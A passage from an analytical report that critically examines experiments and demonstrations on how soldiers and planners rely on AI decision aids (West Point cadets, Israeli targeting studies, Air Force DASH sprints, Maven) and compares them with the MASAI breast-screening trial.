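Cadets switched their answer to follow wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). There were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the wrong one had been right at first. Each of these switches is therefore an added error, unless the participant would have changed their answer without the advice.

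But the advice was right in about half of those rounds, so participants had no wrong advice to follow. Some of the participants who received wrong advice had already made the same mistake, so the advice could not have misled them. The percentage depends on which of these rounds the tester counts.

| Rounds counted | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
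| Rounds with wrong advice (about half) | 20 of 258 (8%) | 143 of 796 (18%) |
| Rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a right first answer (rough estimate) | 20 of 199 (10%) | 143 of 414 (35%) |

The second row is close to Kahn and colleagues' own estimates for wrong-advice rounds, which are 8.3% for cadets (95% interval from 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). They adjusted these estimates for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The third row is based on the assumption that first answers were right as often as during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians). The true rates may have been lower because of the time limit, or higher because people had learned from the feedback.

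The 3.9% depends on the aid's 50% error rate in the experiment, so it would predict how often cadets make added errors in the field only if the aid there were also wrong half the time. The 8.3% can be combined with a different error rate. If an aid is wrong on 5% of aircraft, and cadets react to it as they did in the experiment, they will follow wrong advice on about 4 aircraft in 1,000 (0.05 × 0.083). They will follow it more often if the aid's better record makes them less careful.

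The figures for rejecting correct advice are more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues coded this as algorithm aversion and counted it in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds (229 of 516) and 45.1% of the civilians'. They concluded that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion.

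Kahn and colleagues defined following the advice as switching to it. A cadet who answered "friendly", received the correct advice "friendly" and kept the answer could therefore count as having rejected the advice. They write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which would exclude this cadet, but their totals suggest that they kept all rounds with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the reported 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, close to the reported 1,592. If the analysis had included only contradictions, both totals should have been about half as large, because random advice contradicts half of all first answers in a two-way choice.

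So the 44% very probably includes people who had agreed with the aid from the start. If all 516 rounds are in the count, the advice was correct in about 258 of them. Cadets who were right 77% of the time at first would have disagreed with it in only about 59 of those 258, or 11% of all rounds. Even cadets who guessed would have disagreed in only about 129. Most of the 229 "rejections" were therefore probably cases of agreement. This is an inference from the published totals, and Kahn and colleagues do not report it.

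If the inference is right, the experiment does not show that rejecting correct advice was more common than accepting wrong advice. It also does not show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to the aid, despite the similar figures of 44% and 45%. Cadets were probably right more often at first, which gave them fewer chances to reject a correction. The comparison of the two groups on wrong advice is still valid, because a switch to wrong advice can only follow a disagreement. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the aid.

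### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helps cadets to use AI appropriately. Part of their evidence is that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while civilians' rates were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary table gives higher overall rates, of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians.) Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but the well-tested adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the other. The result therefore shows that cadets responded to the description, but it doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad.

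Cadets also knew more about AI. About 14% of them answered both AI quiz questions correctly, compared with 25 of the 9,000 people in the original survey. Yet in the adjusted analysis, neither AI background nor practice scores were significantly linked to following wrong advice. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, the more knowledgeable participants should have made fewer of these errors. The analysis tested for a straight-line relationship, however, so it could have missed a curved one like that found by Horowitz and Kahn.

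There are other possible explanations. The cadets all came from one American academy and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. Cadets may also have taken a military exercise from their own academy more seriously than members of the public took a survey. The civilians' practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing, so many of them either found the task very hard or were not trying, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

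The two groups also answered at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter, because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. Their argument is convincing for people's ability to recognise aircraft but less convincing for their willingness to believe an algorithm. Many people used a chatbot for the first time in those three years, which could have made them more trusting of AI or more alert to its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from the later date. A new survey of civilians would show whether the date matters.

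Finally, the design cannot detect omission errors. Participants always answered before any advice arrived, so no cadet could miss an aircraft because the aid had failed to point it out. The finding that cadets are less prone to automation bias therefore applies only to commission errors, and there is no figure for cadets to compare with the omission errors in Skitka's flight task.

### Approving strikes with a replica targeting system

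Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky came closer to real operations in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, they reconstructed the interface of an AI targeting system used by a military and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their project plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes scenarios in which participants assess intelligence about a target, supplied by either AI or human analysts. They wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because of the AI's limitations and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its errors.

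Shereshevsky (2026) summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference. The abstract is slightly more cautious, saying that explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the advice. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

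However, approval rates don't measure accuracy. In a hypothetical example, officers consider 100 proposed strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are not. They approve 70 when the proposals come from human analysts and 60 when the same proposals come from an aid. Those totals don't show how many unsound strikes the officers approved in each case.

| Source of the proposals | Sound strikes approved | Unsound strikes approved | Total approved | Wrong decisions |
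|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 60 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Aid, if officers reject the unsound strikes | 60 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Aid, if officers reject more sound strikes | 50 | 10 | 60 | 40 |

The last two rows have the same approval rate, but the officers' doubts about the aid prevent ten errors in one and cause ten in the other. Researchers can tell which happened only if they know the ground truth for each strike.

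A preference for human analysts is not necessarily algorithm aversion. Suppose an officer thinks that human analysts are right 95% of the time and the aid 80% of the time. The officer wants to be 60% sure before approving a strike on an empty field, but 90% sure before approving one beside a block of flats. The officer will then accept either source for the strike on the field, but only the human analysts for the strike beside the flats. This produces a preference for human analysts when collateral damage is high, even though the officer applies the same standard to people and software. Whether the officer is biased depends on whether 80% is a fair estimate of the aid's accuracy.

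The same reasoning can explain why more information closed the gap. If the officer can check the evidence behind a recommendation and finds it strong, the aid's general record matters less. But detail may also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, and the explanations in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment did not help people resist wrong advice. A tester could separate the two effects in a targeting task by attaching equally detailed evidence to sound and unsound strikes and checking whether approval rises for both.

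Approval may also reflect the officer's attitudes. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's tables, reports that approval was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. This account is second-hand, but if it is correct, whether a target was approved would depend on who reviewed it.

A lower approval rate doesn't guarantee fewer strikes if the aid proposes many more targets. Shereshevsky illustrates this by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day.

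### Labels on a gunner's screen

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment that, unlike the targeting study, scored each decision as right or wrong and included footage without an aid. The researchers recruited 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Most were in their third year, and almost half had completed a course in military ethics.

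Each trainee played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission with a remote weapon, controlled from a shelter 500 metres away. The trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which an unknown person approached or walked past one of the soldiers. They aimed with a mouse and clicked to fire. Under their orders, they could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent, and they were warned in the briefing that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

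The researchers varied what the person held (a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, a gun or a phone in the other), the person's clothing or gender, and the sharpness of the footage. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of a commercial object-recognition system. The labels were correct in some of these clips and wrong in others, and the remaining clips had no labels. A decision counted as correct if it followed the rules of engagement and the law of war.

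Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees decided correctly. In the sharper clips with a rifle or a camera, there were many errors for the labels to prevent. The published coefficients imply that trainees were right about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the person held a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. In the sharper clips with a gun or a phone, they were right about 95% of the time, which left labels little room to help.

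The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The 81 trainees made 972 decisions, which the researchers divided among four analyses. For the sharper clips with a rifle or a camera, a correct label could have changed a 50% chance of a correct decision to anywhere from about 40% to about 60%, based on the 95% interval. In the blurrier versions of these clips, trainees seemed to do somewhat worse without a label, but one such result among the eight label estimates could easily be chance. Dobos and colleagues' conclusion that the labels had negligible influence is therefore stronger than their data allow.

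They offer two explanations for the result. They had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People also tend to trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar tool. The labels may also have been of little use because the trainees had to judge whether a person had hostile intent, and a label could only help them identify an object. Where civilians carry weapons, knowing that an object is a rifle is not enough to decide whether to shoot.

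### Whether soldiers trust aids too much or too little

Many legal and ethical scholars expect military operators to approve AI recommendations without scrutiny. Kahn and colleagues list reasons why officers might over-rely on an aid: they are under pressure to act fast, they are aware of their own limits in a fast battle, and they have too little technical training to recognise the risks. Dobos and colleagues describe another reason, which they call moral buffering. An officer who acts on a machine's advice can put some of the blame on it and so feel less guilt if the decision turns out badly.

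Shereshevsky objects that this literature overlooks research on algorithm aversion in high-stakes decisions. Dobos and colleagues object that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will pay attention to it, whereas the trainees may have ignored the labels.

The results are compatible because they measure different things. Cadets accepted 8% of an aid's wrong advice, which shows how often wrong advice misled them. Israeli soldiers approved fewer strikes based on an aid's information than on a human analyst's, but that comparison doesn't measure the accuracy of either source. Soldiers could prefer human analysts and still accept more of an aid's recommendations than its accuracy warrants.

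Cadets also changed their answers almost as often in response to a human analyst (6.1% of rounds) as to an AI (6.5%). Their commission errors may therefore have had little to do with automation, since they might have followed a mistaken colleague just as readily. Calling these errors automation bias is reasonable if the term covers any excessive reliance on an aid. But replacing a human analyst with software that makes the same mistakes would not add errors of this kind.

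The results probably differ between tasks largely because participants could see more for themselves in some than in others. The Australian trainees could watch the person throughout the clip, so a label added little. The cadets had only a few seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft, and some took the advice. Israeli participants judging a strike had to depend on information from their source, so it mattered who the source was until they received more detail. Horowitz and Kahn found a similar pattern within a single task. Participants who identified every practice aircraft correctly switched to AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got every one wrong switched more than 25% of the time.

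If this explanation is right, the same officer might ignore an AI's labels on a clear video feed but accept an AI's ranking of targets based on thousands of intercepted messages that nobody has time to read. A test of one aid would then be poor evidence about the other, and asking whether soldiers in general trust AI too much would not be very useful.

### Fatigue, rank and consequences

Press accounts of officers in Gaza approving targets recommended by an AI aid within seconds suggest far less scepticism than participants showed in the Israeli experiments. The accounts may be wrong, but the experiments may also have lacked conditions that make operators less careful.

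The experiments on cadets and soldiers do not show whether fatigue makes operators more likely to accept an aid's recommendations or to ignore them. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of footage. Both are shorter than the roughly 20 minutes that complacency took to appear in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment. An officer near the end of a night shift has a stronger reason to accept a recommendation, because checking it takes effort. But tired operators might instead ignore the aid and fall back on habits they learned before it arrived.

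Participants also decided alone, without a superior present. A lieutenant who overrules an aid may have to explain the decision to a colonel who pushed for its adoption. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who obeyed such an instruction would make commission errors without any personal bias, and a test of individuals would never reveal them. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this in laboratory experiments with teams.

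Participants faced no consequences for choosing wrongly, and nobody died. This makes moral buffering especially hard to test, because people who expect no guilt or blame have no reason to share it with a machine. If the consequences were real, fear of killing civilians might make officers check more carefully, but fear of being the person who overruled a correct warning might lead them to accept it. People who know that researchers are watching may also take more care than usual.

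None of the experiments followed people over months of work with the same aid. If the trainees ignored the labels because the labels were unfamiliar, they might rely on them more after a year of seeing mostly correct ones. Dobos and colleagues discuss moral deskilling, the worry that people who routinely leave ethical decisions to a machine lose the ability to make them. Testing for it would require measuring the same officers' unaided decisions before they start using an aid and again after they have used it for a long time.

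## Demonstrations that compare AI tools with military planners

The cadets and soldiers in these experiments judged one aircraft, target or person at a time. Planning is harder because a staff officer has to come up with the options as well as choose among them. Since 2025, the US Air Force has compared software with people at planning in a series of events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

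In each event, software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. The battle managers work through simulated combat with and without the tools. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the organisers divide command and control into 52 choices, and each event covers one small part of the process.

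The first event, in April 2025, focused on working out which actions are possible and permissible against something on the battlefield. An official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that battle managers first worked without the tools to set a baseline, then used them on "similar but not identical" scenarios. With the tools, they took about a seventh of the time, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. The colonel in charge said the software's errors were on par with human error.

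Because everyone did the unaided scenario first, practice could explain some of the gain in speed, as in Kass's example of the unit with new sensors. The speed figure compares people with and without the software, while the error figure compares the software itself with people. Henley gives no error rate for battle managers using the software.

### Matching weapons to targets

For the second event, in July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a given target. The official claims come from the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, gave DefenseScoop a slightly different version. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on that team, gave a third version in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting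 Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

| | Official account | Ohlund | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Under ten seconds | 16 times faster | About 8 seconds against 16 minutes |
| **Quantity** | 30 times more options | 30 times more solutions | Ten plans against three |
| **Quality** | Accuracy on par with people | Error rates similar to people's | Some plans not completely viable |

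These figures are hard to reconcile. Eight seconds is 120 times as fast as 16 minutes, while ten plans are only about three times as many as three. Ohlund and Claude may have had different tools in mind, or the 16-fold figure may describe operators working with the software, which would mean they took about a minute per problem. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that the baseline run took about 10 minutes. The software clearly produced options much faster than people did, but we can't tell how much faster without a published definition of when the clock starts and stops.

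"Accuracy on par" is even harder to interpret, because it doesn't show whether people and software fail on the same problems. Suppose each fails on 6 of 20 problems. If they fail on the same six, an operator who always adopts the software's plan removes no errors and adds none. If they fail on six different problems each, the same operator removes six errors and adds six, while an operator who could always tell which plan was sound would make none. The U.S. Department of War states that the final demonstrations compared people with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality. The organisers may therefore know which of these outcomes occurred, but the accuracy they published is the software's.

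The developers also had help they would not have in battle. They often sat next to the battle managers during the 45-minute simulations, and some ran their software while airmen explained the problem to them.

### A repair made after the results

According to the official account, a single adjustment would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. This could happen if, for example, a tool gave valid recommendations for 14 of 20 problems and five of its six failures occurred because the software ignored cloud. Correcting that fault should raise the number of valid recommendations to 19 of 20, or 95%.

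That may well be true of those 20 problems, but it is a poor forecast for the next 20. Developers repair the most common fault, and in a small trial that fault has often come up more than usual by chance. If cloud spoils 25% of the plans in the trial but only 5% in general, the repair will raise the general success rate by 5 percentage points, not 25. New problems will also expose faults that the first 20 did not.

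A repair can also cause new failures. Software that now rejects every infrared weapon when there is cloud may reject one that an aircraft could have used by flying below the cloud. The words "would have raised" mean that the 90% was calculated, not measured in a test. To test the repair, the organisers would have to run the new version on problems its developers had not seen, including some in clear weather that the old version handled well.

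### Plans that look right but cannot work

As an example of what went wrong, Claude said the software had paired a target with a weapon that used an infrared sensor, without accounting for cloudy weather that might stop the sensor from detecting the target. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools also produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise particular messages.

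A plan like this is easy to accept because most of it is right. The aircraft is in range, it carries the weapon, and the weapon would destroy the target on a clear day. A battle manager writing the plan alone would probably consider the weather when choosing the weapon, but when reviewing a finished plan may check only what it mentions. Accepting the plan is a commission error, and also an added error if the battle manager alone would have chosen a weapon that works in cloud.

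On Claude's figures, people took 16 minutes to produce three plans, and the software took eight seconds to produce ten. He concluded that a person will have to check such plans for the foreseeable future, and that the eight seconds do not include the time this takes. If a battle manager needs more than about 95 seconds to check each of the ten, the whole process takes longer than it did without the software. Checking only the first plan would be much quicker, but the other nine would then be of little use unless the first one failed.

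Larger numbers of plans make the problem worse. DefenseScoop quotes Ohlund as saying that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of them were valid, 90 of every 300 would be unworkable. No crew can read 300 plans in the middle of a battle, so it has to rely on the software's ranking. A tool whose plans are 70% valid overall could rank a sound plan first for every problem or an unworkable one first for many, and the overall percentage doesn't show which.

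The same percentage also leaves out one of the better arguments for these tools, which is that they can suggest good options a planner might not consider. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without putting anyone in danger. His usual plan would count as valid, so a tool that suggested the satellite would have improved his decision without reducing the number of errors counted.

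### 97% against 48%

In the third event, in autumn 2025, teams from six companies and the Air Force built tools to generate whole courses of action for problems such as how to strike a distant target or where to send aircraft after an attack on their base. Participants came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

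Ohlund himself gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or investigating an unexplained electronic signal, and gave them an hour under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual performance data.

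Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered some of it. The developers of the winning tool had converted all the spreadsheets and text into a form their software could use. The 97% therefore reflects both the software and a good deal of human preparation, and the participants had no similarly well-prepared reference to consult. In a real war, somebody would have to repeat that preparation whenever the data changed.

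The result is still useful despite these caveats, because battle managers may have to deal with satellites and ships they know little about, and software that can always recall a missile's range would then be valuable. But the 48% baseline comes from people working outside their field. A team that included a naval officer and an electronic warfare specialist might have done much better, and would be a more useful comparison if the Air Force could assemble one.

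Another reason to be careful with the 97% is that the simulation could not fully include weather. The organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Unless they also added cloud over a target, a tool could have repeated the infrared mistake without losing marks.

Ohlund also said that his team saw no hallucinations, the incorrect or irrelevant output that language models sometimes produce. But even the best tool produced some invalid plans, so the tools still made errors. A plan can, for example, describe aircraft and missiles accurately and still send a tanker to the wrong place.

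### The best of six tools

The 97% is the best tool's score, and the official account gives no scores for the others. Picking the best performer after a test makes it look better than it is. Suppose six equally good tools each produce a valid plan for 85% of problems in the long run. If each is tested on 20 problems, the top score will average about 94% through luck alone, and there is a 69% chance that at least one tool will get 19 or 20 right. A single tool chosen beforehand has only an 18% chance of doing so.

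| True validity of all six tools | Problems | Average top score |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20 | 94% |
| 85% | 200 | 88% |
| 90% | 20 | 97% |
| 48% | 20 | 62% |

The third row shows that six tools with a true validity of 90% would produce a top score of about 97% if each had 20 problems. The last row shows that if the tools had been no better than the people, picking the best of six would have raised 48% to only about 62%. Selection may therefore have added several points to the 97%, but it can't explain most of the gap between 48% and 97%.

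Chance can't easily explain the gap either, although the official account does not say how many plans the organisers scored. If the percentages are simple shares of plans, the smallest numbers that round to them are 28 valid plans out of 29 for the tool and 10 out of 21 for people. Even with so few plans, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the plans were independent. But they may not be independent, because a tool that writes ten plans for one problem may use nearly the same route in all ten, and one misunderstanding can spoil every plan by the same crew. The number of different problems and crews therefore matters more than the number of plans, and Henley doesn't report how many of either there were.

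### Who judged the plans

Henley also doesn't report who decided whether a plan was viable, or whether the judges knew its source. Judges who had spent two weeks with the developers might have been generous to the software or especially strict with it. Even impartial judges could have mistaken incomplete plans for bad ones. A hurried officer may leave out refuelling because any colleague would know to arrange it, while software fills in every field. And if the judges checked plans against the same spreadsheets that the winning team had loaded into its tool, part of the high score would show only that the tool had copied them correctly.

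An older test of a US Army planning aid handled this better. In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) describe CADET, a tool they developed that turns a commander's outline into a detailed schedule of up to 500 actions. They took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises, along with the plans staffs had written by hand, and used CADET to plan the same attacks. A retired officer then edited CADET's plans, changing no more than 2% to 3% of the entries, so the test compared a staff with a person using the tool, not with the tool alone.

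To hide where the plans came from, Kott and colleagues typed up the handwritten ones and made two versions of every plan. One version had uniform terms and clean spelling, as if a computer had written it, and the other had inconsistent abbreviations and spelling mistakes. Nine officers each graded four randomly assigned plans, never two for the same attack, without knowing how they were made. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical current quality, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans averaged 4.4. CADET and its editor took about 0.4 person-hours per plan, while people familiar with such exercises estimated that a staff would take 16.

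Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET saves time without loss of quality, but their test was too small to establish this. Nine officers each graded four plans, which gives 36 grades, or about 18 on each side, with a standard deviation of about 2. The difference of 0.2 points therefore has a 95% interval of very roughly 1.5 points worse to 1.1 points better. The officers also disagreed widely about the same plans. Some strongly disliked CADET's level of detail and seemed to assume that a staff had wasted its time on it. If the judges in Las Vegas disagreed as much, the share of plans judged viable would have depended heavily on who judged them.

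### What happens when people use the tool

The figures compare plans written by software (97%) with plans written by people (48%). They don't measure how good the software's plans were after a battle manager had read, changed and approved them, which is how the Air Force says it intends to use the tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The crews apparently did revise the software's plans, but the official account doesn't report how many of the revised plans were valid.

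The revised plans could be better or worse than the software's originals. If people repaired two of the three bad plans in every 100 and spoiled none of the good ones, validity would rise from 97% to 99%. If they also spoiled five good plans, it would fall to 94%. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest that some loss is likely when the software is more accurate than the people using it. Even at 94%, the crews would have done far better than they did unaided.

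People may also refuse to use a tool, which testing the software without its users can't detect. The War Zone describes tests by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### The events of 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in an event called MASH. The first proposed possible actions against a target, the second matched weapons to those actions, and the third added the supporting aircraft and other help each option needed. An early error can make the later results wrong too. If each tool is right 97% of the time, their errors are independent, and no tool corrects an earlier mistake, the whole chain is right 91% of the time. If each tool is right 90% of the time, the chain is right only 73% of the time.

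Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, gives no error rates for the tools or the chain. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could now do five or six in that time with the tool. The Air Force Research Laboratory's lead for the event reported a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of plans during the second week. By then the developers had improved the tools and the crews had practiced for a week, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the software. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said analysis was still under way and early trends showed faster decisions.

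Another DASH event followed in July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools, which is the right comparison. A photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) shows researchers analysing the operators' workload. The laboratory's lead said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's cognitive resources. But Henley gives no accuracy figures, and there appears to be no published analysis of any DASH event that counts errors by the same kind of crew with and without the tools.

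Later events may be more realistic but harder to score, because Ohlund wants to give battle managers ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer.

### Twenty soldiers instead of two thousand

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop the Maven Smart System with technology companies, according to *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The best-known result is a comparison with the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* reports that 20 soldiers handled the same workload with Maven.

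This result measures staff and output, not errors. CSET describes targeting without Maven as a manual process with "the potential for errors", which is plausible, since people copying coordinates by hand will sometimes get them wrong. However, that description doesn't establish an error rate, and the new process can also produce errors. The comparison is also between an exercise and a real war two decades earlier, when staffs had slower networks and different sensors, so some of the reduction in staff may be due to those changes.

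CSET describes the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 soldiers split these equally, each would handle 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Even a 1% error rate would mean ten wrong decisions an hour, and comparing staff numbers does not show the actual rate.

The exercises have since shifted to other systems. St Clair (2025), in *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*, describes a December 2025 exercise in which troops tested drones and counter-drone defences while sharing targeting data through Maven. One aim was to give helicopters and air-defence units a common picture of the sky so they could decide faster.

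### The case for quick, imperfect trials

The organisers of DASH would probably answer that much of this criticism misses their purpose. Armed forces often buy software after a company tells them what they need. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the events, told DefenseScoop that he wants the Air Force to find out what it needs first and then ask for exactly that. A two-week trial can help with this even without a control group. The infrared mistake was useful because it showed that the software needs weather data, and one company's trouble with the Air Force's data suggested what the service should release to future bidders.

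The organizers also want results quickly. A careful experiment with many crews and new problems might take a year, and by then the companies would have replaced the software. Ohlund wants tools that the Air Force can swap whenever a better one appears. Keeping the events unclassified lets allies and more companies take part but requires substitute data. If developers can match people's accuracy after two weeks of coding, they can presumably do better with more time.

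This is a good case for using the trials to decide what to build. It also supports the claim that the software is fast, since the difference between eight seconds and 16 minutes is clear without a control group. It doesn't support claims about errors, because those depend on which problems the organisers chose, who judged the plans and what operators did with them.

The Air Force seems to want both uses. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools in the third event was ready for planning staffs, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. But Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth, who works on the same team, told Henley that the organisers designed the process so that they can move a capability, once "validated", to the classified networks that crews would use in a war.

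## Evidence from decision aids in daily use

The Air Force's developers and crews spent about two weeks together in Las Vegas. An aid in daily use may run for years, with tired or bored operators and cases that nobody picked in advance, so records of its use could be better evidence than any demonstration. Their value depends on whether anyone later learns the right answer. After a military decision, often nobody does, whereas in medicine somebody often does because an overlooked tumour usually keeps growing until it causes symptoms.

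### A breast-screening trial that counted the misses

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's national screening programme. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening in which software helped decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, explain that the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were instructed to display the marks only after reading the images themselves. They could see the risk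 score and knew which group each woman was in. They were also instructed to recall women whose risk scores were in the highest 1% for further tests, unless the software had obviously raised a false alarm.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
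| Cancers that appeared between screenings (calculated from published rates) | about 82 | about 93 |

The procedure with AI found 29% more cancers per woman with 44% fewer readings. False alarms hardly changed, so the radiologists had not simply become more willing to call a shadow suspicious.

The last row took longer to fill in because it required two years of follow-up, which Lund University reports all participants had completed by December 2025. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI. That met the trial's aim of ruling out an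 increase of 20% or more, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the gap may be chance, since the groups may have started with different numbers of cancers. But many of the extra cancers would probably have appeared only after those two years, and some perhaps never. The extra invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer, which suggests that AI was not mostly finding harmless growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

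The gap also affects the trial's figures for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects. Gommers and colleagues report 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The denominator is every cancer that anyone found, about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The 420 therefore includes slow-growing tumours that the AI helped to find, while the 355 omits similar tumours that nobody found. This means the ground truth is not fully independent of the aid, even in a very good trial. The number of interval cancers per 1,000 women is a safer comparison because its denominator is the number of women.

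MASAI measures a net effect, like any comparison of separate groups. Under Kallus's limits, anywhere from none to all of the roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group could be added errors. An added error might be a tumour with a risk score of 6 that the only radiologist overlooked and a second would have caught. The trial also tested a whole procedure, in which software shifted the radiologists' effort towards the riskiest images. The military counterpart would be to send a second analyst only the pictures that software ranks as most likely to show a launcher. MASAI provides some reason to try that, but little evidence about what happens when an analyst who has always worked alone starts using software.

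### Whether endoscopists lost skill

An aid can also affect decisions that people make without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a randomised trial of software that marks growths on the screen. The software raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors who get used to such help may find fewer adenomas without it.

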